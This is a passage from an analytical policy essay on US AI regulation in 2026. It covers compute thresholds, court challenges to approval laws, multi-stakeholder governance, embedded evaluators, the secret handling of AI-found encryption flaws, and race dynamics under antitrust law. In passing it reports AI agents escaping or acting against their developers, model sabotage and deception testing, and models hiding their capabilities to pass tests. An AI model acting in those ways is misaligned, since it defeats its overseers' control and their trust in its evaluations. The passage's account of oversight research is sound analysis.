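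By then, ordinary employees were using computers under company policies. If breaking a policy counted as exceeding authorised access, a worker who checked her personal email might be committing a federal crime. Employers cited the act in routine disputes, and prosecutors could choose whom to charge. Courts disagreed about the act's meaning until 2021, when the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that a police officer had not broken it by looking up a licence plate for private reasons, because he was entitled to use the database. The majority warned that the government's reading could make it a crime to embellish a dating profile.

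The case shows that a technology can change faster than a statute, and that a bad definition can last for 35 years. But it fits poorly with Dickinson's preference for broad standards, because "authorized access" was a broad phrase, and much of the trouble came from attaching prison sentences to it. Dickinson also does not show that older trespass laws would have dealt adequately with hackers on another continent.

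The lesson for AI bills is to define offences narrowly, reserve prison for deliberate violations and set a date for Congress to review the law. FRONTIER follows part of this advice by making only wilful violations of an emergency order a crime. The Sanders bill is much more likely to repeat the mistake of 1986, because its term "human intelligence" is at least as vague as "authorized access".

### How computing thresholds age

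FRONTIER, like California's SB 53, covers models whose training took more than 10^26 operations. President Biden used the same threshold in 2023, when no publicly known model had reached it. The threshold is convenient because a company can estimate the number of operations before training begins, but the same number produces more capable models as developers find more efficient methods.

Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained in two years with an eighth as much computing power could match one that needs 10^26 operations today. It would be just as dangerous but fall far below the threshold. Developers can also improve a small model by training it on a larger one's answers or letting it work longer on each question, and neither method adds much to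 the operations counted toward the threshold.

Meanwhile, computing gets cheaper, so more companies will be able to afford 10^26 operations, and some of their models will be unremarkable. Over time, a fixed threshold therefore covers unimportant models and misses some important ones. FRONTIER would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, so the official could exclude the unimportant models but could not add the important ones.

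How a regulatory threshold should change over time depends on the danger. A model's hacking skills matter relative to the defences it faces, so last year's best model for hacking may be fairly harmless once companies have used newer models to repair their software. It therefore makes sense for a hacking threshold to rise as the best models improve. Help with making a virus is different, because human bodies can't be patched the way software can. If a capability of this kind is dangerous in 2026, a cheap model that has it in 2029 is probably just as dangerous, and more people can run it.

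One replacement is to regulate companies by how much they spend, as FRONTIER does for its heavier duties. Spending is harder to reduce with a clever training method, and a spending rule exempts small businesses. But under the July text, those duties apply only to developers that also have revenue, so a laboratory that spent $2 billion and sold nothing would escape the annual audits. A spending rule would also miss a small team with an unusually efficient model.

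Another option is to test capabilities directly, as the NSA does for hacking under Executive Order 14409. This comes closest to measuring what regulators care about, but a company has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law requires the test. Combining a threshold with a test would avoid most of this difficulty. Models above a low threshold for computing power or spending could get a short, cheap test, and only those that showed dangerous abilities would face an audit or an approval process. Officials would still need to update the test, and a model that hid its abilities could pass it.

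### Would an approval law survive in court?

Approval rules face constitutional objections in the United States that audits mostly avoid. The most important comes from the First Amendment, because courts are very suspicious of "prior restraints", which require people to get permission before they speak. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film-licensing system and held that a censor must act quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. If publishing a model counts as speech, a licensing system for models would have to meet similar requirements.

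Courts have not settled whether the First Amendment protects AI output. The encryption cases of the 1990s treated some software as speech, but in 2025 the judge in the Character.AI case declined, at an early stage, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. A law aimed at what a model can do, such as breaking into a bank's computers, would be easier to defend than one aimed at the content of its answers. A law like China's, which requires models to give politically acceptable answers, would almost certainly be struck down.

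FRONTIER's emergency orders look legally safer than a general licensing rule because they apply to one model at a time, expire, and require the Secretary to justify them. A judge who regarded the model as speech could still object to the 45-day wait. Audits don't restrain anything, but companies might object to publishing the reports, citing a 2024 decision in which a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report on their content policies.

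The SAFE AI Act's resident evaluators could conflict with the Fourth Amendment, which normally lets a business object before officials inspect its records. The Supreme Court exempts closely regulated industries, but in 2015 it said it had recognised only four: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. Congress could avoid much of the legal risk by letting companies take objections to a neutral official before an inspection.

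Private regulators raise a different problem, because Congress cannot give private bodies the power to make binding law. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone-subsidy scheme in which a private company calculated the charges, because a federal agency kept the final say. FRONTIER follows that pattern by letting evaluators refer a model to the Secretary but not ban it. A pure version of Hadfield and Clark's system, in which companies had to obey a private regulator's own rules, would be more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

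The Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that agencies need clear permission from Congress to decide questions of great economic importance, and in 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. Both rulings make it risky to build an approval system out of old export laws. They also mean that if Congress leaves a phrase such as "unacceptably dangerous" undefined, judges will eventually decide what it means.

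### Six months without a medical model

Dickinson argues that regulators tend to be too cautious because the public sees only one kind of mistake. If the FDA approves a drug that kills people, newspapers and Congress will blame the agency. If it delays a drug that would have saved lives, nobody can identify the patients who died without it. An office that approved AI models would have the same incentives.

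Suppose a new general-purpose model could prevent 10,000 deaths a year through better diagnosis once every hospital uses it, but approval delays its release by six months. Hospitals adopt it steadily over five years. In the first year after the planned release date, the delayed model prevents 250 deaths instead of 1,000, so 750 more people die. That number grows because every later stage of adoption also comes six months late, and it reaches 5,000 by the time all hospitals use the model.

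A review that results in 5,000 deaths would have to prevent at least as many. If it guards against a disaster that would kill a million people, it would have to reduce the chance of that disaster by at least half a percentage point. The table shows how the result changes with the assumptions.

| Case | Lives lost to delay | Reduction in the chance of a million deaths needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
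| Six-month delay | 5,000 | 0.5 percentage points |
| Thirty-day delay | about 820 | 0.08 points |
| Six months, but an older model already prevents 8,000 of the deaths | 1,000 | 0.1 points |
| Six months, and the delay holds up five equally useful models | 25,000 | 2.5 points |

Half a percentage point is a large reduction in risk to expect from one review. The experts in the Delphi survey might think it achievable for a model with dangerous capabilities, but few people would expect it from a review of an ordinary upgrade. This is a good reason to require approval only for models that fail an initial test. An annual audit that costs $20 million and delays nothing would pay for itself if it reduced the chance of the same disaster by just 0.0002 percentage points, again valuing each life at $10 million.

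The 5,000 deaths are also partly avoidable. The FDA might have to review the diagnostic tool anyway, and if the two reviews ran at the same time, approval of the underlying model might add little or no delay. Officials could let hospitals use the model on the developer's servers while they decided whether to allow its public release, since radiologists are unlikely to use it to build weapons. This compromise would not work for an open-weight model, because the developer could not expect the weights to stay private once thousands of hospitals had them.

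## Why involve companies, academics and nonprofits as well as governments?

Two of the three bills that would let the US government block a dangerous model would leave the testing to private organisations, and all three need companies to give the testers access. The argument's fourth premise is that some division of work like this is unavoidable, because no single kind of actor can supply the rules alone. Someone who accepts that AI needs further rules can still reject this premise. Governments write tax law without giving taxpayers a seat on the drafting committee, and it isn't obvious why AI developers should get one.

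### Who decides what the rule is

In multi-stakeholder governance, companies, academics and nonprofits help make or oversee rules alongside governments. People often confuse it with other arrangements that give companies influence.

| Arrangement | Who decides what the rule is | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | Officials, after hearing privately from interested groups | The draft bill Anthropic circulated in Congress |
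| Self-regulation | Companies | The White House accord of September 2026 |
| Co-regulation | Companies write the details and a government enforces them | Safety frameworks under California's SB 53 |
| Treaty | Governments | The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI |
| Multi-stakeholder governance | Officials, companies, academics and nonprofits, under a published procedure | The drafting of the EU's code of practice |

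Lobbying differs from multi-stakeholder governance mainly in procedure. Anthropic showed its bill to members of Congress in confidence, so its critics could not respond to it until Politico published the text. In an open multi-stakeholder process, a campaign group can read a company's proposal and object before anyone adopts it.

The White House accord calls for outside evaluators, but it is still self-regulation because the companies police themselves and no evaluator, academic or nonprofit signed it. Dario Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

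### What each group can contribute

Governments can force companies to comply. California can subpoena OpenAI's records, fine the company and ask a judge to restrain it, whereas a professor can only ask for the records. Companies have the unreleased models, the logs of what those models did, and most of the engineers who understand them. Academics can supply methods that weren't chosen to suit a client. For example, economists designed the trial in Gujarat that made pollution auditors more honest, which neither the factories nor their auditors had much reason to propose. Nonprofits can pursue questions that officials and companies would rather avoid, as Protect Democracy is doing with its lawsuit over the secret federal testing framework. They can also speak for people who would otherwise have no voice, such as the parents of children who use chatbots.

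A good rule depends on facts about how models behave, how criminals work and how people get hurt, and different groups hold these facts. If any of these facts is missing, the rule will probably be worse.

One objection is that a government can learn what companies know without sharing power with them. Tax inspectors learn a great deal about companies' finances through audits and penalties, and officials could likewise hire engineers, inspect laboratories and demand documents. This works best when officials know what to ask for. California's attorney general says OpenAI answered subpoenas about its escaped agents mostly with public information and redacted messages, and no subpoena can obtain an engineer's hunch that a test is measuring the wrong thing. Officials therefore need to hear from companies, but that doesn't mean companies need a vote.

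The argument from legitimacy is that people have more reason to accept a rule if those it affects helped to make it. Elections give people some say, but they work badly for AI because decisions made in Washington and Sacramento shape models that people use in Nairobi and Jakarta. A Kenyan researcher can't vote for a US senator but could comment on a draft standard.

Nonprofits are unelected too, though, and may represent their donors better than the public. Attending a long series of drafting meetings also takes time and money. A large developer can send lawyers to every session, while a small charity sends one volunteer to a few. Chesterman's view is that standards have the most legitimacy when publicly accountable institutions endorse them, and this seems the right answer. Wide participation can improve a draft, but someone voters can remove should be responsible for the result.

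### How the internet did it

Supporters of shared governance usually point to the internet. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, writes many of the standards that let computers exchange data. Anyone can join its mailing lists, and people take part as individuals. Its working groups settle technical questions by "rough consensus" rather than formal vote. The chair judges whether the group has dealt with every serious objection, though some members may still disagree.

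This process can lead to decisions that industry opposes. In 2016 a banking trade group asked the IETF to keep an old feature in a new encryption standard, because banks used it to inspect traffic on their own networks. The feature also made it easier for someone who stole a key to decrypt previously recorded messages. The working group refused, and the IETF published the standard without the feature in 2018.

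The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California nonprofit created in 1998, coordinates domain names such as those ending in .com and .org. Domain-name businesses, technical experts and internet users help to choose its board, and governments have an advisory committee. The US government gave up its oversight role in 2016. In 2019 ICANN removed the price limits on .org names, although nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments opposed this. Later that year a private-equity firm agreed to buy the organisation that runs .org for $1.1 billion. Nonprofits campaigned against the sale, California's attorney general urged ICANN to reject it, and ICANN did so in April 2020. Public comments alone had not saved the price limits, but the campaign against the sale succeeded with the attorney general's support.

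The comparison with AI fails on enforcement. IETF standards hardly need enforcing, because a product that ignores them can't communicate with everyone else's. A developer that ignores an AI safety standard has no such problem, and may release its model sooner than a rival that follows it. ICANN also has practical power over its industry, because a domain missing from the central directory won't work for most people, but AI models don't have to be listed in any central directory.

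Another difference is that some of what a regulator needs to know about frontier models, such as the details of a successful attack, would be dangerous to make public. The IETF can argue in public because everyone has to read its standards anyway.

### How Europe wrote its code

The European Union tried something closer to this model when it wrote the code of practice for its AI Act. Drafting began in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants, among them developers, small businesses, academics, copyright holders and campaign groups. Independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, chaired four working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November, December and March, took comments on each, and finished in July 2025, more than two months late.

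Some of the changes favoured the companies. The early drafts required developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination, but the third draft made this optional. Reporters Without Borders left the process the same month because it thought the code neglected threats to reliable information. Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that developers had their own workshops with the chairs while most other participants had far less access. The final code requires every signatory with one of the most capable models to assess four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A developer must also look for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but has more discretion over which ones it identifies.

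The companies got less of what they wanted on outside testing. Google had criticised compulsory third-party testing in February 2025, but the final code requires independent evaluators for the most capable models. A developer is exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer has searched properly and can't find a qualified evaluator. Meta refused to sign, and said the code went far beyond the Act.

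The code's first list of signatories had 26 companies, including Amazon, Microsoft and the French developer Mistral, but no major Chinese developer. A company could spend ten months trying to soften the code and then refuse to sign it, but the AI Act would still apply, and the company would have to show compliance some other way.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Once the rules exist, a company can also bring in outsiders to check what it does. Until recently, this mostly meant letting them test a model shortly before release. OpenAI has supported outside evaluations of early model versions since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 the tests covered deception, hacking and the planning of laboratory work. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said it reported outsiders' findings in its own documents "where possible and relevant". OpenAI therefore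 decided which findings were relevant enough to include in the account that most people would read.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot study of the risk that AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' intentions. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw "chains of thought", the text a model produces while working through a problem. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers can't see the redacted material, but they can learn whether it matters from someone who has seen it.

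METR (2026) also reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers the danger from models that automate AI research. Some of its evidence came from its earlier review of a different Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. For that review, METR had seen five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to mark each place where its conclusions depended on private evidence. It published its original and updated reviews, with an appendix on the differences, so outsiders could check how its view had changed. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report along similar lines.

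The two leading American developers have since gone further. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), and Transluce and Goodfire (which study how models work internally). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

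The right to ask evaluators for a delay can be harmful because evaluators sometimes worry about keeping their access. An evaluator that refuses too often may be given a narrower scope in the next agreement.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that US regulators station inside large banks. Unlike bank examiners, whose reports are confidential, METR can publish its findings. But a bank can't remove its examiners, and the agency that employs them can order the bank to change what it does. METR is at Anthropic by invitation and can only warn people if it finds something alarming. Even examiners with legal powers miss things. US regulators had dozens of staff inside JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when its traders in London lost more than $6 billion.

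### Do companies keep their voluntary promises?

In 2023, the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, such as testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. It did not set up a body to check whether the companies complied, so academics checked instead. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed scoring guide to score all 16 signatories on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was 52 per cent. For protecting model weights, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

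These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. A company that guards its model weights well but doesn't disclose how gets a zero, though there are decent reasons to keep security details private. A high score can also mislead, because a company can describe a safeguard it rarely uses. Evaluators embedded in the company could check some of this, which is a reason to have them and academics do different parts of the job.

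A promise with a deadline is easier to check. In a pledge linked to the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. By that March, 12 of 20 had done so. The Future of Life Institute has a panel of experts grade companies on a wider range of safety practices. In July 2025, the highest grade among seven companies was Anthropic's C+. These grades depend on the panel's view of good practice, so they are weaker evidence of broken promises than missed deadlines are.

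Nonprofits can also embarrass companies that break their promises. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but did not publish safety information about it until weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians signed a letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of violating the Seoul pledge. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

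### The encryption flaws of 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic's researchers used an AI model to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private, and published them. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected a system that anyone relied on, so there was little reason to keep them secret.

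Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed the next, more dangerous discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the flaws were not an immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They had also restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

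*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that these conversations began in the summer and that Google took part to a lesser extent. The companies had not cracked encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. According to VandeHei, the Trump administration asked them to pause.

Accounts differ on exactly what the government asked for. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the NSA wanted the two companies to leave any further cryptography research to a small team that coordinated with the agency. It also cites a report that OpenAI's chief research officer told staff in mid-November to stop using AI on such problems, warning that a breakthrough could "melt the internet". *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites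 Reuters' sources, who said that Anthropic had held back since October and Google since November. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that on 8 December the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause. The companies' joint statement doesn't mention a pause.

A few companies and a spy agency made the decisions, and the public still can't tell whether the agency gave advice or something closer to an order. VandeHei writes that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than people know, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he thinks the encryption flaws were handled smartly.

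### Who was missing

On 2 December the NSA warned the public that the discoveries were "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). In a separate statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even cybersecurity experts struggled to work out how serious the problem was, and that the price of bitcoin plunged.

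The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian cryptography standards in the United States, might have cleared this up. But in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026) points out that its only statement named no algorithms and didn't seem to address the secret findings. Academic cryptographers were mostly silent too. As Soghoian understands it, those who know the details have promised to keep them secret and could lose access if they talk.

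Other people hinted at the missing details. The chief executive of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company whose staff had received a briefing, advised everyone to assume that both main families of web encryption, RSA and elliptic curves, were affected. Two people familiar with the findings told the Financial Times that the most widely used form of RSA was safe. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that a common elliptic curve was "broken" in the technical sense. A hospital IT manager deciding which systems to replace first had to choose between these accounts.

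### Should the research slow down?

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts caution about publishing such discoveries but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that encryption became trustworthy because people spent decades attacking it in the open, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest in the field because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, makes a similar case in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research* (2026), warning that limits on finding flaws could leave Americans more exposed.

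The companies' account partly supports Goldwasser. If two laboratories separately found weaknesses within months of each other, a third could do the same in a country where the NSA has no influence. A pause in the United States would then give an attacker a head start.

The best argument for a pause is that it would limit what could be stolen. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work, and nobody can steal an attack that hasn't been developed. A pause would also hurt defenders less than Goldwasser implies, because they already know they need to move to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics and is designed to withstand quantum computers. Finding an even better attack on the old systems wouldn't change that advice, although it might make people hurry.

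It would be a serious mistake, however, to stop testing the new encryption systems. If everyone is about to depend on them, this is the time to find their flaws. Anthropic published work on the mathematics behind them on 30 November. A sensible rule would distinguish between attacks on encryption that people are abandoning and attacks on its replacement. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, so restrictions on research into attacks on the old encryption could be temporary, though many other organisations will take longer to move.

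The rules the NSA is reportedly considering look broader. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026) describes them as "sweeping". According to Constantin's *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (2026), they could require security clearances and let the agency see findings first. The US government normally gives clearances only to its own citizens, so a clearance requirement would exclude many of the academics best able to test the new systems.

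The NSA also has a conflict of interest, since it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. In 2006 NIST adopted a random-number generator that the NSA had promoted. Researchers warned the following year that it could contain a back door, and NIST withdrew it in 2014, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion. If the NSA saw new weaknesses first, it could use them before anyone else could fix them.

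### What a formal process would have changed

In the United States, officials from several agencies already use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to tell a manufacturer about a software flaw the government has found or keep it secret for spying. The NSA provides the secretariat, and no one outside government has a seat, so extending the process to flaws found by AI companies would have left out companies, academics and nonprofits.

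A better model comes from 2008, when the researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the internet's address system that could let criminals send people to fake websites. He and other experts met secretly at Microsoft, where competing companies agreed to release their fixes on the same day that July. The details leaked about two weeks later, but by then many operators had installed the fix.

A similar group in 2026 could have included the companies, the NSA, NIST and a few independent cryptographers whom the government trusted with the details. NIST could have issued a single warning that told hospitals and banks what to replace first. The cryptographers could have questioned the companies' belief that the new standards were unaffected, and said publicly whether they agreed. The group could also have set a date for publishing the findings, so that secrecy would not continue by default. Goldwasser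 wants companies, security agencies and researchers to work more closely together. Soghoian wants cryptographers to be briefed and free to talk, and NIST to speak for the government.

A group like this would not have solved everything. Each extra member could have leaked the details, and replacing the world's encryption takes years, rather than the few months that Kaminsky's group needed. Once the affected algorithms were named, attackers would also have known where to look. The group could only have advised on the pause, because the NSA would probably not have let outsiders overrule it on a matter of national security.

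### Does participation let companies define their own duties?

Shared governance often lets companies shape their own rules. Under SB 53, each developer writes the framework that California holds it to, and the White House accord contains only promises that the companies were willing to make. Critics are right that including a nonprofit can make such an arrangement look more independent than it is.

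Companies are much less able to write their own duties when a public body can act without their consent. This is also harder when outsiders can examine the evidence behind companies' claims, when the public can see how a rule or finding changed, and when companies can't escape scrutiny by withdrawing. The European code, METR's work at Anthropic and the encryption case meet these conditions to very different degrees.

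| Condition | EU code of practice | METR at Anthropic | Encryption flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public body can act without the companies' consent | Yes, under the AI Act | No | Unclear, since the NSA has not explained its authority |
| Outsiders can examine the evidence | Partly, through comments and meetings | Yes, for six METR staff | Only some, and under secrecy |
| The public can see what changed | Yes, in the published drafts | Mostly, subject to redactions | No |
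| A company can't escape by leaving | Yes, the Act still applies | No | Unclear |

The European process did best because the companies were negotiating how to obey a law that already bound them. METR has better access to evidence than most participants in that process had, but Anthropic can withdraw that access.

The fourth premise is therefore too strong if it means that governments can't make rules without the companies' agreement. Europe made its law first, then invited nearly 1,000 participants to work out the details. The premise is much more convincing as a claim that governments need companies' help to find out whether the rules work. Even the NSA, which claims to employ more mathematicians than anyone else in the country, relied on companies to report what their models could do.

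Congress could strengthen the position of outside evaluators without giving companies more say over the rules. The FRONTIER Act would do this by giving licensed evaluators a legal right of access, although a developer could still replace one that asked too many questions.

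## What keeps companies and governments from cooperating within a country?

An outside evaluator can confirm that one company is being careful, but that doesn't slow its rivals. A developer that spends three extra months on safety tests may lose customers, investors and engineers to one that doesn't. Companies that would all prefer to be careful can therefore end up rushing.

### Two versions of the race

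Suppose two companies, A and B, each choose between caution and speed. In each cell, the first number is what A gets and the second is what B gets. Higher numbers are better.

| | B is cautious | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **A is fast** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is cautious, A gets 5 by moving fast and 4 by being cautious. If B moves fast, A gets 2 by moving fast and 1 by being cautious. A therefore does better by moving fast whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both move fast and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

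In the second version, a company gains less by racing past a cautious rival, so the 5 becomes a 3.

| | B is cautious | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is cautious** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A is fast** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Here A does best by copying B. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a hare if they doubt the others. Let p be the probability A assigns to B being cautious. For A, caution is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and speed is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so caution is better if p is above one half. In the first table, speed is worth 2 + 3p, which is always 1 more than caution, so A does better with speed however much it trusts B to be cautious.

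In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield identified five things that make caution more attractive, and the tables show how each works. One is a smaller reward for cheating, which is the change from the first table to the second. Another is a larger reward for joint caution. If the 4s in the first table became 6s, caution would be the better choice whenever p was above one half. The third is protecting the cautious company from heavy losses. If it got 1.5 instead of 1 against a fast rival, the trust needed in the second table would fall from one half to one third. The fourth is a worse outcome when both companies move fast. Lowering that payoff from 2 to 1.5 would also reduce the trust needed to one third. The fifth is trust itself, which matters only once the payoffs resemble the second table.

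A legal penalty works even when companies don't trust each other. If a regulator took 2 from the payoff of every fast company in the first table, a fast company would get 3 against a cautious rival and 0 against a fast one, and it would do better by being cautious in both cases. Askell and her co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, think penalties of this kind help explain why drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety, even though those companies also gain from reaching the market first.

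Repetition can also help. Suppose the companies play the first game repeatedly, and each stays cautious until the other cheats. A company that cheats gets 5 once and then 2 in every later round, instead of 4 in every round. Staying cautious gives a higher expected total if the chance of another round is above one third. But the rival has to notice the cheating, and there has to be a next round. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid progress would make the race more like a single game. Anthropic's chief executive worried about such progress in September 2026, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors (Amodei, 2026).

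### What the companies did in 2026

Some of the year's events look like a stag hunt. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among those who signed. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI also postponed its stock-market listing while it worked on safety, and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

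A request for rules is weak evidence that companies are in a stag hunt, however, because companies in a prisoner's dilemma want a referee even more. Embedded evaluators are also a small burden compared with a delay. Companies have kept the freedom to drop or loosen promises that might have slowed them down. In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training, and OpenAI's framework still lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a risky model.

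The tables also assume that both companies are equally placed, which they aren't. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive proposed slowing down. A slowdown protects the leader's position. A company in third place might value joint caution at only 2.5, which would make speed its better choice even in the second table.

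So the companies seem to be in a stag hunt over safeguards that burden them little, and in something closer to a prisoner's dilemma over speed. The best evidence against this is OpenAI's decision to shelve a finished model, but the company released a successor within two months.

Amodei's remedy is a "race to the top", in which a careful company makes caution profitable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had won them over. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is an anecdote from an interested party, but OpenAI did adopt embedded evaluators about two months after Anthropic promised them. The mechanism should work best for practices that engineers like and that cost little revenue.

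After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American power companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Askell and colleagues compare it with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, which most observers consider less successful. A likely reason is that the nuclear institute works with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions. AI companies have no such regulator in the United States.

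### Is it legal to slow down together?

Companies could build trust by talking to each other, but antitrust law limits what rivals may agree on. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without considering any benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which prohibits an agreement if it harms competition more than it helps. A shared method for testing models would probably fall under this more lenient test. An agreement to improve models more slowly is riskier, because it resembles an agreement to produce less. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause even if outsiders could verify it.

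Amodei wrote that companies would need a narrow government waiver for certain conversations about safety. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division in California, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The case rests almost entirely on public statements, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026). The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's reply as acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They want triple damages and a court order. They don't claim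 that the safety concerns are fake or object to the companies asking the government for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

The companies can argue that each may lawfully decide on its own to slow down, and that praising a rival's essay does not create a contract. But safety may be a poor defence if a court finds that they agreed to slow down together. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

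Even a weak lawsuit can change the companies' incentives. If the expected legal cost reduced the reward for joint caution in the second table from 4 to 3.5, each company would need to be two-thirds sure, instead of half sure, that the other would be cautious before choosing caution itself. If the cost reduced the reward to 3 or less, caution would never be the better choice.

In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether AI companies needed special protection from antitrust law. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). One noted that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that keep competitors out. Another thought Congress would write rules that would soon be obsolete, while agencies could easily amend or withdraw guidance. In *How to Govern the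 Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose structured safety talks instead.

Several of the experts favoured a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a plan. Such a letter could reassure the companies' lawyers, but it would not stop private plaintiffs from suing, so it would not have prevented the subscribers' case. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Under a proposal in Lawfare, the agencies would reinstate and update the guidelines, and say that they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason.

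In 2015, Congress passed a law that protects companies from antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff backed a similar exemption in July for AI laboratories that share threat information. That exemption would help laboratories warn each other about a newly discovered attack on a model's safeguards, but it wouldn't cover an agreement on how fast to develop AI.

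The simplest way to avoid the problem is for the government to set the limit. Companies that obey the same statute have not made an agreement with each other, and the subscribers say they do not object to that. So although antitrust law hinders private coordination, it is a weak argument against regulation.

### Who knows what

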